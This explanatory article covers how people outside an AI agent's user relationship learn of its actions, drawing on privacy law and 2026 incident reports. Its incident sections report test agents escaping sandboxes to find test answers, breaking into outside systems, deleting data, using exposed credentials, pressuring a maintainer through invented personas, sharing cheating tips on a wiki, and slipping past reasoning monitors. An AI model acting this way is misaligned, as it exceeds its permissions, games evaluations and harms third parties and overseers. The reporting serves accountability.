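# Notifying people who are not users when an AI system acts on or about them

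## What does notifying a non-user mean, and what is it for?

Notifying non-users means telling them that an AI system has acted on or about them. A non-user is a person or organisation that the system affects but that neither operates it nor gives it instructions. The issue arises most often with AI agents, which take actions such as browsing, sending messages or changing records with little step-by-step supervision.

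Suppose a renter asks a personal agent to find a flat. The agent finds a promising listing, searches the web for the landlord's name, and reads some old reviews and a news story about a court case involving someone else with the same name. It emails the landlord to ask about a viewing, then moves the viewing from Tuesday to Thursday in the flat's shared booking calendar because Thursday suits the renter. The agent keeps a record of every step, which the renter can read but the landlord cannot. The landlord can see the email and the changed booking, but has no way to know that software wrote the email, or that the agent searched for their name and found a story about someone else.

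The errands in this invented case are ordinary. OpenAI sells personal agents, called dots, that watch for apartments across websites, help rearrange volunteers' shifts and, once the user approves, start refund requests, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (September 2026) reported that they also schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. Most of these errands involve someone other than the user.

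The renter is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an AI system to work and on whose behalf it acts. The developer is the company or group that built the model or agent. Other writers divide the roles differently. For example, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the user, who gives instructions, from the deployer, which runs the system and serves it to users. The term "operator" is enough here because the landlord mostly wants to know on whose behalf the email was sent.

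### Five ways of being affected

An AI system can research a non-user, contact them, depict them, decide about them, or change their systems or records. Three of these happened to the landlord in one afternoon. If the renter then had the agent make a joke video with the landlord's face and voice, the agent would have depicted the landlord. If a letting site used an AI system to score landlords and dropped this landlord's listings, the system would have decided about them.

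How much the person can find out without being notified varies a great deal. Someone who receives an email knows about it, but may not know who or what wrote it. A changed booking is eventually discovered, possibly when someone turns up on the wrong day. Research usually leaves no trace that the landlord could see. A video can circulate for months among people the landlord never meets. A decision may arrive as a refusal that doesn't mention AI, or the person may hear nothing. So if the aim is simply that the person should know, the acts that most need a notice are often the ones where the operator could most easily skip it.

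*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives similar examples: the recipient of an agent's email, the audience for its post on a social platform, and the person whose account it modifies through another company's software. The paper adds that for business agents with access to many tools, just identifying everyone affected is a hard engineering and governance problem. The renter's agent affected one landlord, but a company's agent with access to the customer database, mail server and calendar may affect thousands of people in a day, some of whom appear only as a line in a file.

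### What a notice consists of

Notice is information given to an affected person about what was done, who did it, and what they can do about it. Anyone designing a notice has to decide when and how to deliver it, who should receive it, and what it should contain.

Notice can come before, during or after the act. The agent could ask the landlord before moving the viewing, identify itself in the email, or report the search a week later. Delayed notice is notice that the operator gives after the act because earlier notice would defeat a legitimate purpose, as when a bank checks an account for fraud. Research on privacy notices, which tell people how software uses their data, suggests that timing matters. Phone owners get more from a notice that appears when an app tries to access their contact list than from one shown at installation, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of a 2015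 review by Florian Schaub and colleagues there.

A push notice goes to a person who hasn't asked for it, like the letter a company sends after losing customers' data. A lookup gives the information only to someone who asks for it or checks a record. One form is the subject-visible log, where people can see who has consulted or used their data. Lookups don't interrupt anyone, but they help people who already suspect something, and the landlord has no reason to suspect a web search.

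Instead of notifying the individual, an operator can inform the public through a register or a posted sign, or send reports to a regulator that has staff to read them. These routes suit cases where the operator cannot find the people concerned, or where the pattern across thousands of cases matters more than any single case.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an affected third party may need to know only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible, and a route to correction. The full technical trace would often be worse, because it can expose other people's data and few landlords could read it. An action identifier links the short notice to the full trace. It is a reference number that lets an affected person point to one specific act of an AI agent when asking about it or challenging it. The landlord can use it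 to ask about the calendar change of Monday at 14:10 without seeing the renter's instructions. Shi and DiFranzo write that people who did not delegate the task may be unable even to find the process for objecting if they have no such identifier.

The notice should name whoever answers for the act, for a reason long recognized in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer science usually models two parties, the agent and its programmer or user, whereas agency law adds the third party who deals with the agent. That third party needs to know who is responsible for the deal in order to judge whether to enter it. If a human agent hides the fact that they act for someone else, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. This fallback doesn't work with software, which cannot pay a judgment. Riedl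 and Desai expect payment systems to supply much of the missing information in ordinary online sales, since a seller's software already requires a card or an account. They see a gap in dealings that come before any such check, such as a bot's restaurant reservation. An email to a landlord could be another example.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is the European Union's main law on the use of personal data. Under the GDPR, the "data subject" is the person whom the data describe, and the "controller" is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that Spain's data protection authority took the view in February 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not move responsibility away from the controller that deploys it.

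### Four purposes

A notice can help detect, limit, or contest harm, or deter whoever might cause it. A notice that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

The simplest purpose is detecting errors. If the renter's agent has mixed up two people with the same name, the landlord is the person best placed to notice. Notice can also limit harm if it arrives in time. A landlord who hears on Monday that the viewing has moved can put it back, or warn the other applicant who had booked Thursday, but by Friday can only apologise. Nobody can unsend an email or reliably recall a copied file, so for acts like these only notice beforehand can limit harm.

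Contesting an act takes more than information about it. Shi and DiFranzo, following earlier work on public accountability, treat contesting as a procedure in which someone can question an act, judge it and require a correction. A log can serve as evidence in that procedure but cannot replace it. The log also has to be kept long enough to be used. If the operator deletes it after a week and the landlord discovers the search after a month, the landlord has no record to base an objection on.

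Deterrence affects the operator, mostly before the agent acts. A renter who knows that the landlord will learn of the search may tell the agent to skip it or to check the name more carefully. Chan and colleagues observe that when people delegate to other people, monitoring regimes may exist to reduce information gaps, shape incentives or trigger enforcement. The last two do not require the person affected to do anything personally with what they learn.

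### Why notice is neither consent nor explanation

Notice only informs a person, while a request for consent also lets them refuse. The two are easy to confuse because privacy notices so often appear next to an "accept" button. The landlord in the example has no such button, and the renter's approval of the agent's plan does not count as the landlord's. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who never dealt with it, and leaves the question open.

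Requiring consent from everyone affected would be unworkable for many ordinary acts. The agent would have to contact the landlord to ask whether it could look the landlord up. Repeated requests also wear people out. The same paper cites cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask web visitors to accept tracking, as a case where people began responding out of habit instead of making an informed choice. Consent is also given to a plan, which the agent may change as it works. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first already has the address. A notice written afterwards can report what the agent did, including the attempts that failed.

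Because notice is weaker than consent, an operator should not gain permission to do something just by disclosing it. Telling the landlord about a defamatory video, for example, does not make the video acceptable. Notice is useful in addition to rules about what agents may do, but replacing those rules with notice would shift the work of objecting to the people with the least information.

Notification also differs from explanation. Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns whether one can understand why a system produced a particular output. The landlord can learn that an agent searched their name for a renter even if no one can say why the model chose one search result over another. And an explanation doesn't help someone who never learns that the agent acted.

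### The affected person as an additional overseer

When the renter checks whether the agent did the job, everything seems fine because a viewing is booked for Thursday. The landlord would spot a clash in their own diary or a court case involving the wrong person in seconds, but the renter has no reason to look for either mistake and would suffer little from them.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that an automated checker can share the blind spots of the agent it checks when both rely on the same model, context and sources. The person described provides independent evidence, including facts that neither the operator nor the software had.

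The best-measured example of this comes from medical records, though it doesn't involve agents. For *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed 136,815 patients, of whom 29,656 replied. One in five of those who had read a note about their visit reported a mistake, and 40% of those who found one thought it was serious. The very serious mistakes included wrong diagnoses, wrong medications and notes about the wrong patient. These errors occurred even though clinicians have strong reasons to avoid them. The figures should be discounted somewhat, because fewer than a quarter of the patients replied and the survey recorded what they perceived. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, a smaller study in which 12.4% of patients (26 of 210) identified errors, notes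 that some reported errors may be disagreements between patient and clinician. It also cites earlier evidence that the errors patients called very serious usually did seem clinically important.

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named this kind of oversight "fire alarms". The US Congress waits for aggrieved outsiders to complain, whereas in "police patrols" it inspects agencies itself. Alarms take the overseer almost no effort, and the prospect of one may deter an agency from misbehaving. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review later work on the idea. People complain about mistakes that hurt them but not about mistakes in their favour, much as students query only low grades. Those with extreme interests may raise the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. In Cameron and Gordon's own analysis of elections,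 an alarm from a challenger informs voters only if voters can verify it with almost no effort; otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake.

All of this applies fairly directly to the landlord. A landlord may not report that the agent has confused them with a more distinguished person of the same name. One who dislikes AI may object to every email. A complaint that "some bot changed my calendar" is also easy to dismiss, which is another reason to use action identifiers, since they let whoever receives the complaint match it to a record.

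### How many people a notice helps

A rough model is enough to compare one notice system with another:

people helped = number affected × share reached × share who understand × share able to act

Each share is a share of the people left over from the step before. Take a purely hypothetical case in which a faulty agent puts an error into 10,000 people's booking records and the operator sends all of them a notice. It reaches 60% of them, or 6,000 people. Half of those understand it, which leaves 3,000, and a third of those can do something about it:

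10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 1,000

Nine in ten people get nothing from the notice, although no single step looks disastrous. In this model, delivery, which an operator tracks by counting letters sent, has the least room for improvement. Perfect delivery, with the other steps unchanged, would raise the number who benefit to about 1,667. Perfect understanding would raise it to 2,000, and a correction route that everyone who understood could use would raise it to 3,000.

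The actual shares can be low. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites several field and laboratory studies in which users routinely ignored such messages. In slides for a 2019 USENIX conference, Florian Schaub wrote that a notice should be relevant, understandable and actionable, the last two of which correspond closely to the model's last two factors. Even people who find an error themselves often don't act on it. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*, a nationwide Swedish survey, about 41% of mental health patients who had found an error or omission in their record did nothing about it, as did 42% of other patients who had found one. These percentages don't distinguish people who could not act from people who thought it wasn't worth the trouble, so the share able to act is a generous estimate of the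 share who acted.

The model can also understate the benefit of notice, because it counts people one at a time. If a single recipient reports the fault and the operator repairs the agent, all 10,000 benefit. The model also assumes that everyone notified has something to fix. If only one record in ten contained an error, and the shares stayed the same, the notice would help 100 people and take up the attention of 5,900 others.

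The formula leaves out deterrence. An operator that must be ready to tell 10,000 people what its agent did to their records has to keep a log of what the agent did, and may find the fault while writing the notice. It may also decide that the agent should not have write access to those records. These effects can occur even if every recipient throws the notice away. But they depend on a real chance that somebody, perhaps a journalist or a regulator, will read one and make trouble for the operator. An operator that learns from experience that nobody does will probably take less care.

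Notification also has drawbacks, which fall on different people. Operators have to spend money tracing whom their agents affected, sending the notices and answering the replies. Notices take up recipients' attention, and each pointless one makes the next easier to ignore. The people who use agents lose some privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes a paradox in which the records needed to hold an agent to account can become a form of surveillance, and a notice also passes part of that record to someone else. For example, a renter who has an agent look up a landlord because of rumours about harassment has good reason not to want the landlord told.

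## What do people learn today when an AI agent affects them?

People often learn nothing when an AI agent affects them. In their published documents, developers rarely promise that an agent will identify itself to outsiders, and they almost never describe how an outsider could object to something it did. In the summer of 2026, several organisations learned that agents under test had broken into their systems. Some found out only because the company running the tests went back through its own records.

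### What agents disclose by default

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that can do most of a task unaided and change things in other systems. Each product also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Twelve are chat applications, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five work mainly through a web browser or directly on a user's device, and 13 are platforms on which companies build agents for their own business processes. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including its price, the approvals it needs and how it identifies itself to other systems.

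A study of 30 AI agents found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI, either to users or to third parties. For 21 of them, it found no documented default. A landlord who gets an email from a renter's agent therefore can't count on being told that software wrote it.

These findings come from public documents. The researchers tried some products through demos and accounts, but they ran no experiments on how the agents behave. Their entries use "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that a feature was absent. An agent with no documented default may therefore still introduce itself as AI in its emails. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries and could have reported such behavior. This makes it only slightly less likely that many agents identify themselves without documentation saying so, because just four of the 30 sent substantive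 comments. On the 13 business platforms, the company that uses the platform to build an agent probably decides what the agent tells outsiders.

### Whether an outsider can object

Shi and DiFranzo looked for a wider set of safeguards in 63 public documents about agents. Forty-six were research papers, and most of the others were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded which features each document made clearly visible:

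| Feature | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Control over the tools an agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| Points at which a person or rule can stop the agent | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A route for challenging an action | 1 |

Nearly half of the 63 documents make it clear that agents affect people other than the user. One of Shi and DiFranzo's examples is a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. Only one document clearly describes how someone like that passenger could have the action reviewed.

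Shi and DiFranzo chose the audit's documents for their technical detail, so the sample does not represent agents in general. One person also did most of the coding. Most of the documents are research papers, and someone writing a paper about a coding agent has little reason to describe how people can complain. Companies may also have procedures that they don't publish. The share of agents with a route for complaints is therefore probably higher than one in 63. But coding errors alone could not explain the difference between the one document that describes such a route and the 37 that describe records of the agent's actions. If the coder had missed nine out of ten complaint routes, the corrected count would still be only ten documents.

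Public visibility is also a fairer test for non-users than for users. A renter who pays for an agent can write to the company's support desk or read the help pages in the app. The landlord has no account or contract with the company, so an unpublished complaints procedure is of little use to them.

### Hugging Face finds an intruder

Documents can make a developer look better or worse than it is, but a series of accidents in 2026 gives some evidence of actual conduct. In each, a company or public body was training or testing agents, which acted on outside systems without anyone's authorisation.

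On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but said the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let software into an account, and promised to contact affected parties directly as required.

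The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring how well its models could break into computer systems with some safeguards switched off. The agents had got out of a closed test environment to look for the test's answers. According to a technical report OpenAI later published, they compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, having learned of the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face.

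On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could now match their evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's staff with detecting and stopping the activity on their own systems.

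Hugging Face therefore knew about the break-in without any notice from OpenAI, but it was looking for an unknown attacker. For three days OpenAI, the company responsible, treated itself as a possible victim. Its notice was still useful because Hugging Face could then work with a company that held the attacker's logs and wanted to help.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent had forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal server, and OpenAI shut the server down. It resumed such cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

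OpenAI did contact one outside company quickly. On 6 July, the day after responders discovered the takeover, it reported a flaw in the server's software to the software's maker, JFrog. Security teams have long reported flaws to software makers, but they have no comparable routine for telling an organisation that an AI agent has been using its systems. OpenAI also did not yet know that there was any such organisation to tell.

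The agents also found login details left exposed online and used them to access accounts belonging to people who had no part in the tests. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported four such accounts on four other services, plus a few more from other tests. It promised to notify the owners of the services. The account holders, who need to change the exposed login details, would then depend on the services to tell them.

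### Organisations that had noticed nothing

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, the company had found three intrusions into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open.

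Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had detected anything. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that one organisation had still not heard from Anthropic when it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. Anthropic said in a follow-up report that it had notified all affected parties, presumably including the third organisation.

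Unlike Hugging Face, these organisations found out only through the notice. Better monitoring might have helped them, but many organisations could not afford the software Hugging Face had to watch for anomalies or the specialists to interpret the results. The intrusions were serious enough to matter to the victims. In one, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data and, according to the follow-up, also deleted records.

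The follow-up disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, that the July review had missed. The AI agents that Anthropic used to search the records had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. OpenAI's announcement led to the first discovery and preparations for METR's investigation led to the second, so without this outside pressure four organisations might still not know about the intrusions.

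After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other cases as severe or worse, but there may have been milder ones.

Using AI to search for an AI's mistakes also risks the shared blind spots that Shi and DiFranzo warn about. Anthropic tested monitors designed to read a model's written reasoning and flag reckless behaviour, and found that they would have missed one of the July incidents. The model had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitors treated this description as accurate. An affected organisation would know that its own servers are real, but it can only check them once it knows that something may have happened.

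It is also hard to decide who counts as affected. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose systems Claude then entered. In its July account, Anthropic counts that company among the three organisations and says the registry was notified, but does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the January intrusion included reading one person's personal information. Notifying the organisation that held this information would not by itself inform that person.

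### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI's review of its past tests found another intrusion that the affected organisation had apparently missed. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent reached individual patient or client records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

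Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) uses press reports and OpenAI's account to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email outlined how the agent had got in and named an affected page and file. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on official emails and texts that also show delays within the government.

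By the rough model of how many people a notice helps, OpenAI's email scored well on content because it described the intrusion specifically enough for a technician to start work. But it went to an address for general enquiries, where it arrived among everything else the public sends, and after reading it the agency took another 11 days to contact the sender. A phone call to the agency's security team would probably have helped more than a better-written email.

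### Activity that people could see but not trace

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to notify people its agents had already interacted with. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

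A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and refused it without needing a notice. The people who received the messages had no obvious way to know that an agent had written them under invented names, or that a government institute was running the agent. AISI itself found out on 28 July, when its security staff investigated unusual traffic leaving its systems. It ended the tests within an hour of the alert.

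Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosts the project. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Going through GitHub made sense because a platform can message users even when the sender doesn't know who they are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the published account to 4 August, a week after the discovery.

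The moderators of DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, received no explanation while AI agents were filling it with messages. OpenAI's agents used the wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 more edits in one week.

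About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name, so a moderator would have no particular reason to believe it. The public learned the likely source in early September from Nightingale's report and Reuters. OpenAI then confirmed the incident without saying when it had learned of it. Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Nightingale also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had seen the activity and shut the agents down. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that a developer may discover what its agents have done and not tell the public.

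The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Such a report can help a regulator spot a pattern, though it doesn't help a volunteer who is deleting thousands of pages by hand.

Other people then began searching the web for similar traces. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), one group of volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Much of this lacks independent confirmation. On most of these sites, the volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not tell which company ran the agents. A teacher running a chemistry wiki would likewise have plenty of evidence but not know which company to complain to. An action identifier that pointed to the operator would have solved this problem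 if the agents had attached it.

Larger organisations can do some of this work themselves. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation that runs Wikipedia investigated its own systems and traced several kinds of unauthorised activity to OpenAI agents. The activity included attempted edits to Wikipedia and failed attempts to compromise a note-taking tool. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the person running the software discloses it and volunteer editors approve. The agents bypassed this rule, which suggests that requiring disclosure gives a site little protection against agents whose operators don't know they are on the site.

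### How long the notices took

The timing of a notice depends on how long the operator takes to discover what its agents did and how long it then takes to tell someone.

| Who was affected | Agents acted | Operator discovered it | Operator gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Three organisations, Anthropic tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, reaching two |
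| One organisation, Anthropic test | January | August | By 9 September |
| GitHub users, AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August |
| Services Australia | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |

In most of these cases, operators took longer to discover what their agents had done than to notify those affected afterwards. For Services Australia, about 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI discovered the access, and about 26 passed between the discovery and the email. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the email forward by about three weeks, but OpenAI could have shortened the first eight weeks only by examining its agents' activity sooner. A duty to notify is therefore weak unless operators must also check their agents' activity, and on its own it could even reward them for not checking.

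The remaining delay comes partly from choosing between speed and completeness. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving Australian agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic moved faster and got part of its explanation wrong. In July it described the intrusions as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that interpretation despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic said its earlier analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly.

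Anthropic's approach seems better for the people affected, because holding back urgent facts until an explanation is ready mainly benefits the sender. An organisation that has just suffered an intrusion needs to know which systems the agent entered, when, and what it took or changed, so that it can close the security gap and check for damage. It can wait to learn why the model did it, and the operator can correct that explanation later.

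The number of notices has also grown quickly. Only a handful of incidents were public in July, but by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported in early October that the company was still working through about 50 petabytes of data, and that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. OpenAI's description also covers models that used internet access in unintended ways, so the total is not a count of break-ins.

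### People targeted by someone misusing a model

In all of these accidents, the operator was a known organisation that could notify those affected once it understood what had happened. Someone who uses an agent to commit fraud or steal secrets is also an operator, but will not warn the victims. The developer may be the only other party with a record of the attack.

Developers do look for such customers. In its October report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI (2025) describes studying patterns in an attacker's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges with a model. These patterns can give a developer good grounds for closing an account, but the developer needs different information to warn a victim. From a request to polish a fraudulent email, a developer may learn a great deal about the sender but nothing about who will receive it. When an agent carries out the attack itself, its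 logs are more likely to contain the target's name or address, so the developer has a better chance of finding someone to warn.

A developer has those logs only if the attacker runs the model on the developer's servers. When Hugging Face first described the attack, it could not tell whether the agents used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have had logs to search, and Hugging Face could not have expected a call on 20 July.

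## Must organisations tell people about data gathered elsewhere?

In the European Union, an organisation that obtains someone's personal data from another source must usually tell that person within a month. This duty doesn't apply to people acting for purely personal reasons, and an organisation may publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. AI makes both exceptions more important, because agents let private individuals research strangers easily and developers train models on data about more people than they could plausibly contact.

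### What Article 14 requires

The GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has separate notice rules for data that people hand over (Article 13) and data that an organisation gets elsewhere (Article 14). A landlord who fills in a form on a letting site gets an Article 13 notice, but Article 14 applies if a relocation company has an AI agent search the web for information about the same landlord.

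The company must then give its name and contact details, its purpose and legal basis for using the data, and who will receive them. It must also state how long it will keep the data and how the landlord can see or correct them, object to their use, or complain to a regulator. *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained*, a lawyer's commentary, notes that Article 14 adds two items to the Article 13 list: the categories of data and their source. Someone who filled in a form already knows both, but for the landlord they may be the most useful part of the notice, since a reference to a court report could reveal that the agent has confused two people.

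However, a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lets an organisation describe the source in general terms if it cannot give the origin of the data because it used various sources. A company that bought a merged database may be in that position. The operator of an agent that logs every page it opens can usually identify the sources, so it would have a weaker case for writing only "public websites".

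The company can wait at most one month. If it uses the data to contact the landlord, it must give the information by the first communication, and if it plans to pass the data to someone else, by the first disclosure. An agent may send an email two minutes after searching for a name, so in practice the notice has to be in the email or linked from it.

Article 14 does not generally require the company to mention that an AI agent did the search. The company must disclose fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, but looking up a landlord before a viewing is unlikely to count as one. Whether the email must reveal that software wrote it is a separate question. The GDPR protects only living people, so a company whose systems an agent has entered is not entitled to an Article 14 notice about its own business data.

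There are four exceptions. The company need not tell the landlord what the landlord already knows. It is also exempt if a law expressly provides for the collection and protects the person's interests, or if professional secrecy requires confidentiality. The fourth exception applies when notice would be impossible, take disproportionate effort, or seriously damage the purpose of the processing. For example, a bank checking a suspected money launderer may have good reason to delay telling that person.

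An organisation that relies on this last exception still has to protect people's interests, including by making the information public. The GDPR's recitals mention the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as things to consider, but give no threshold at which the effort becomes disproportionate.

There is no specific exception for data that an organisation holds only briefly. This is awkward for operators of AI agents, which may read hundreds of pages about dozens of people to answer one question. To notify them all, the operator would have to identify each person and find their address, which means collecting more data about people it had no interest in. A sensible regulator would probably accept that this effort is disproportionate for people whose names the agent only came across, but that argument is much weaker for someone the operator named in the instructions.

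### A renter's agent and the company behind it

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". The recitals give correspondence, address books and social networking as examples, provided that the activity has no connection with professional or commercial work. A renter who reads about a landlord while looking for a home, and keeps the results private, probably falls within the exemption and so has no duty under Article 14 to tell the landlord anything.

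But the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. It refused to apply it to a Swedish church volunteer who had described colleagues on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003) or to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). In 2018 it held that notes Jehovah's Witnesses took on strangers they visited while preaching door to door were not purely personal either.

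Under *Lindqvist*, a renter who posts the agent's findings on a public landlord-rating site is likely to lose the exemption. The other two rulings are harder to apply. Searching for a stranger is arguably directed outside the home, as the camera was, but on that reading the whole GDPR would apply to a private person who looks up a plumber, which is hard to reconcile with the recital's reference to personal online activity. Research for one's own use is more likely to be exempt than not, although the courts have not settled the question for AI agents.

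The result may differ if the roles are reversed. When a landlord has an agent research applicants, the research has a commercial connection because the property earns rent. Even a landlord with only one flat therefore probably owes the applicants a notice.

The company that provides the agent cannot use the household exemption. Under its recitals, the GDPR applies to organisations that provide the means for personal or household processing. Whether the company must notify the landlord depends on its role, because Article 14 binds only the controller and not a "processor", which handles data on someone else's instructions. If the company only carries out the renter's search, it may be a processor for an exempt user, in which case nobody has to notify the landlord.

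The company becomes a controller when it uses the material for its own purposes, such as training its next model on the agent's logs. It then needs a legal basis, and Article 14 applies to it directly. It could still argue that finding and contacting everyone named in millions of logs would take disproportionate effort. In the Spanish authority's view, an agent's autonomy does not shift responsibility away from the controller, so a business that deploys an agent remains responsible. But that view doesn't make anyone a controller when an exempt renter alone chooses the purpose.

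A private detective hired by the renter would be running a business and could not claim the household exemption. The renter can now get some of the same research from software without involving anyone who clearly owes the landlord a notice. Lawmakers wrote the exemption so that data protection law would not cover people's address books, and they had no reason to consider software that could research the people listed in them.

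### Six million people and a website notice

Poland's data protection authority tested the disproportionate-effort exception in 2019. Bisnode, a business information company, had taken data on more than six million people, many of them sole traders, from public registers. It emailed a notice to the roughly 90,000 people whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for everyone else.

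Bisnode argued that writing to the others would cost too much, estimating that registered letters would come to about €8 million, or around €1.30 a person. The authority rejected the argument because Bisnode had postal addresses or phone numbers for these people, and the GDPR does not require registered post. It fined the company about €220,000 and ordered it to inform them. In December 2019 a Warsaw court upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business, but set aside the fine and the part of the decision about people who had closed their businesses.

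More than 12,000 of the 90,000 people who received the email, or about 13%, objected to Bisnode's use of their data, a high rate for a privacy notice. If everyone else had objected at the same rate, Bisnode would have received about 800,000 objections. The real number might have been much lower, since replying to an email is easier than answering a letter, and people who list an email address in a business register may differ from those who don't. But even at a tenth of that rate, around 80,000 people would have objected, most of whom had no reason to visit Bisnode's website.

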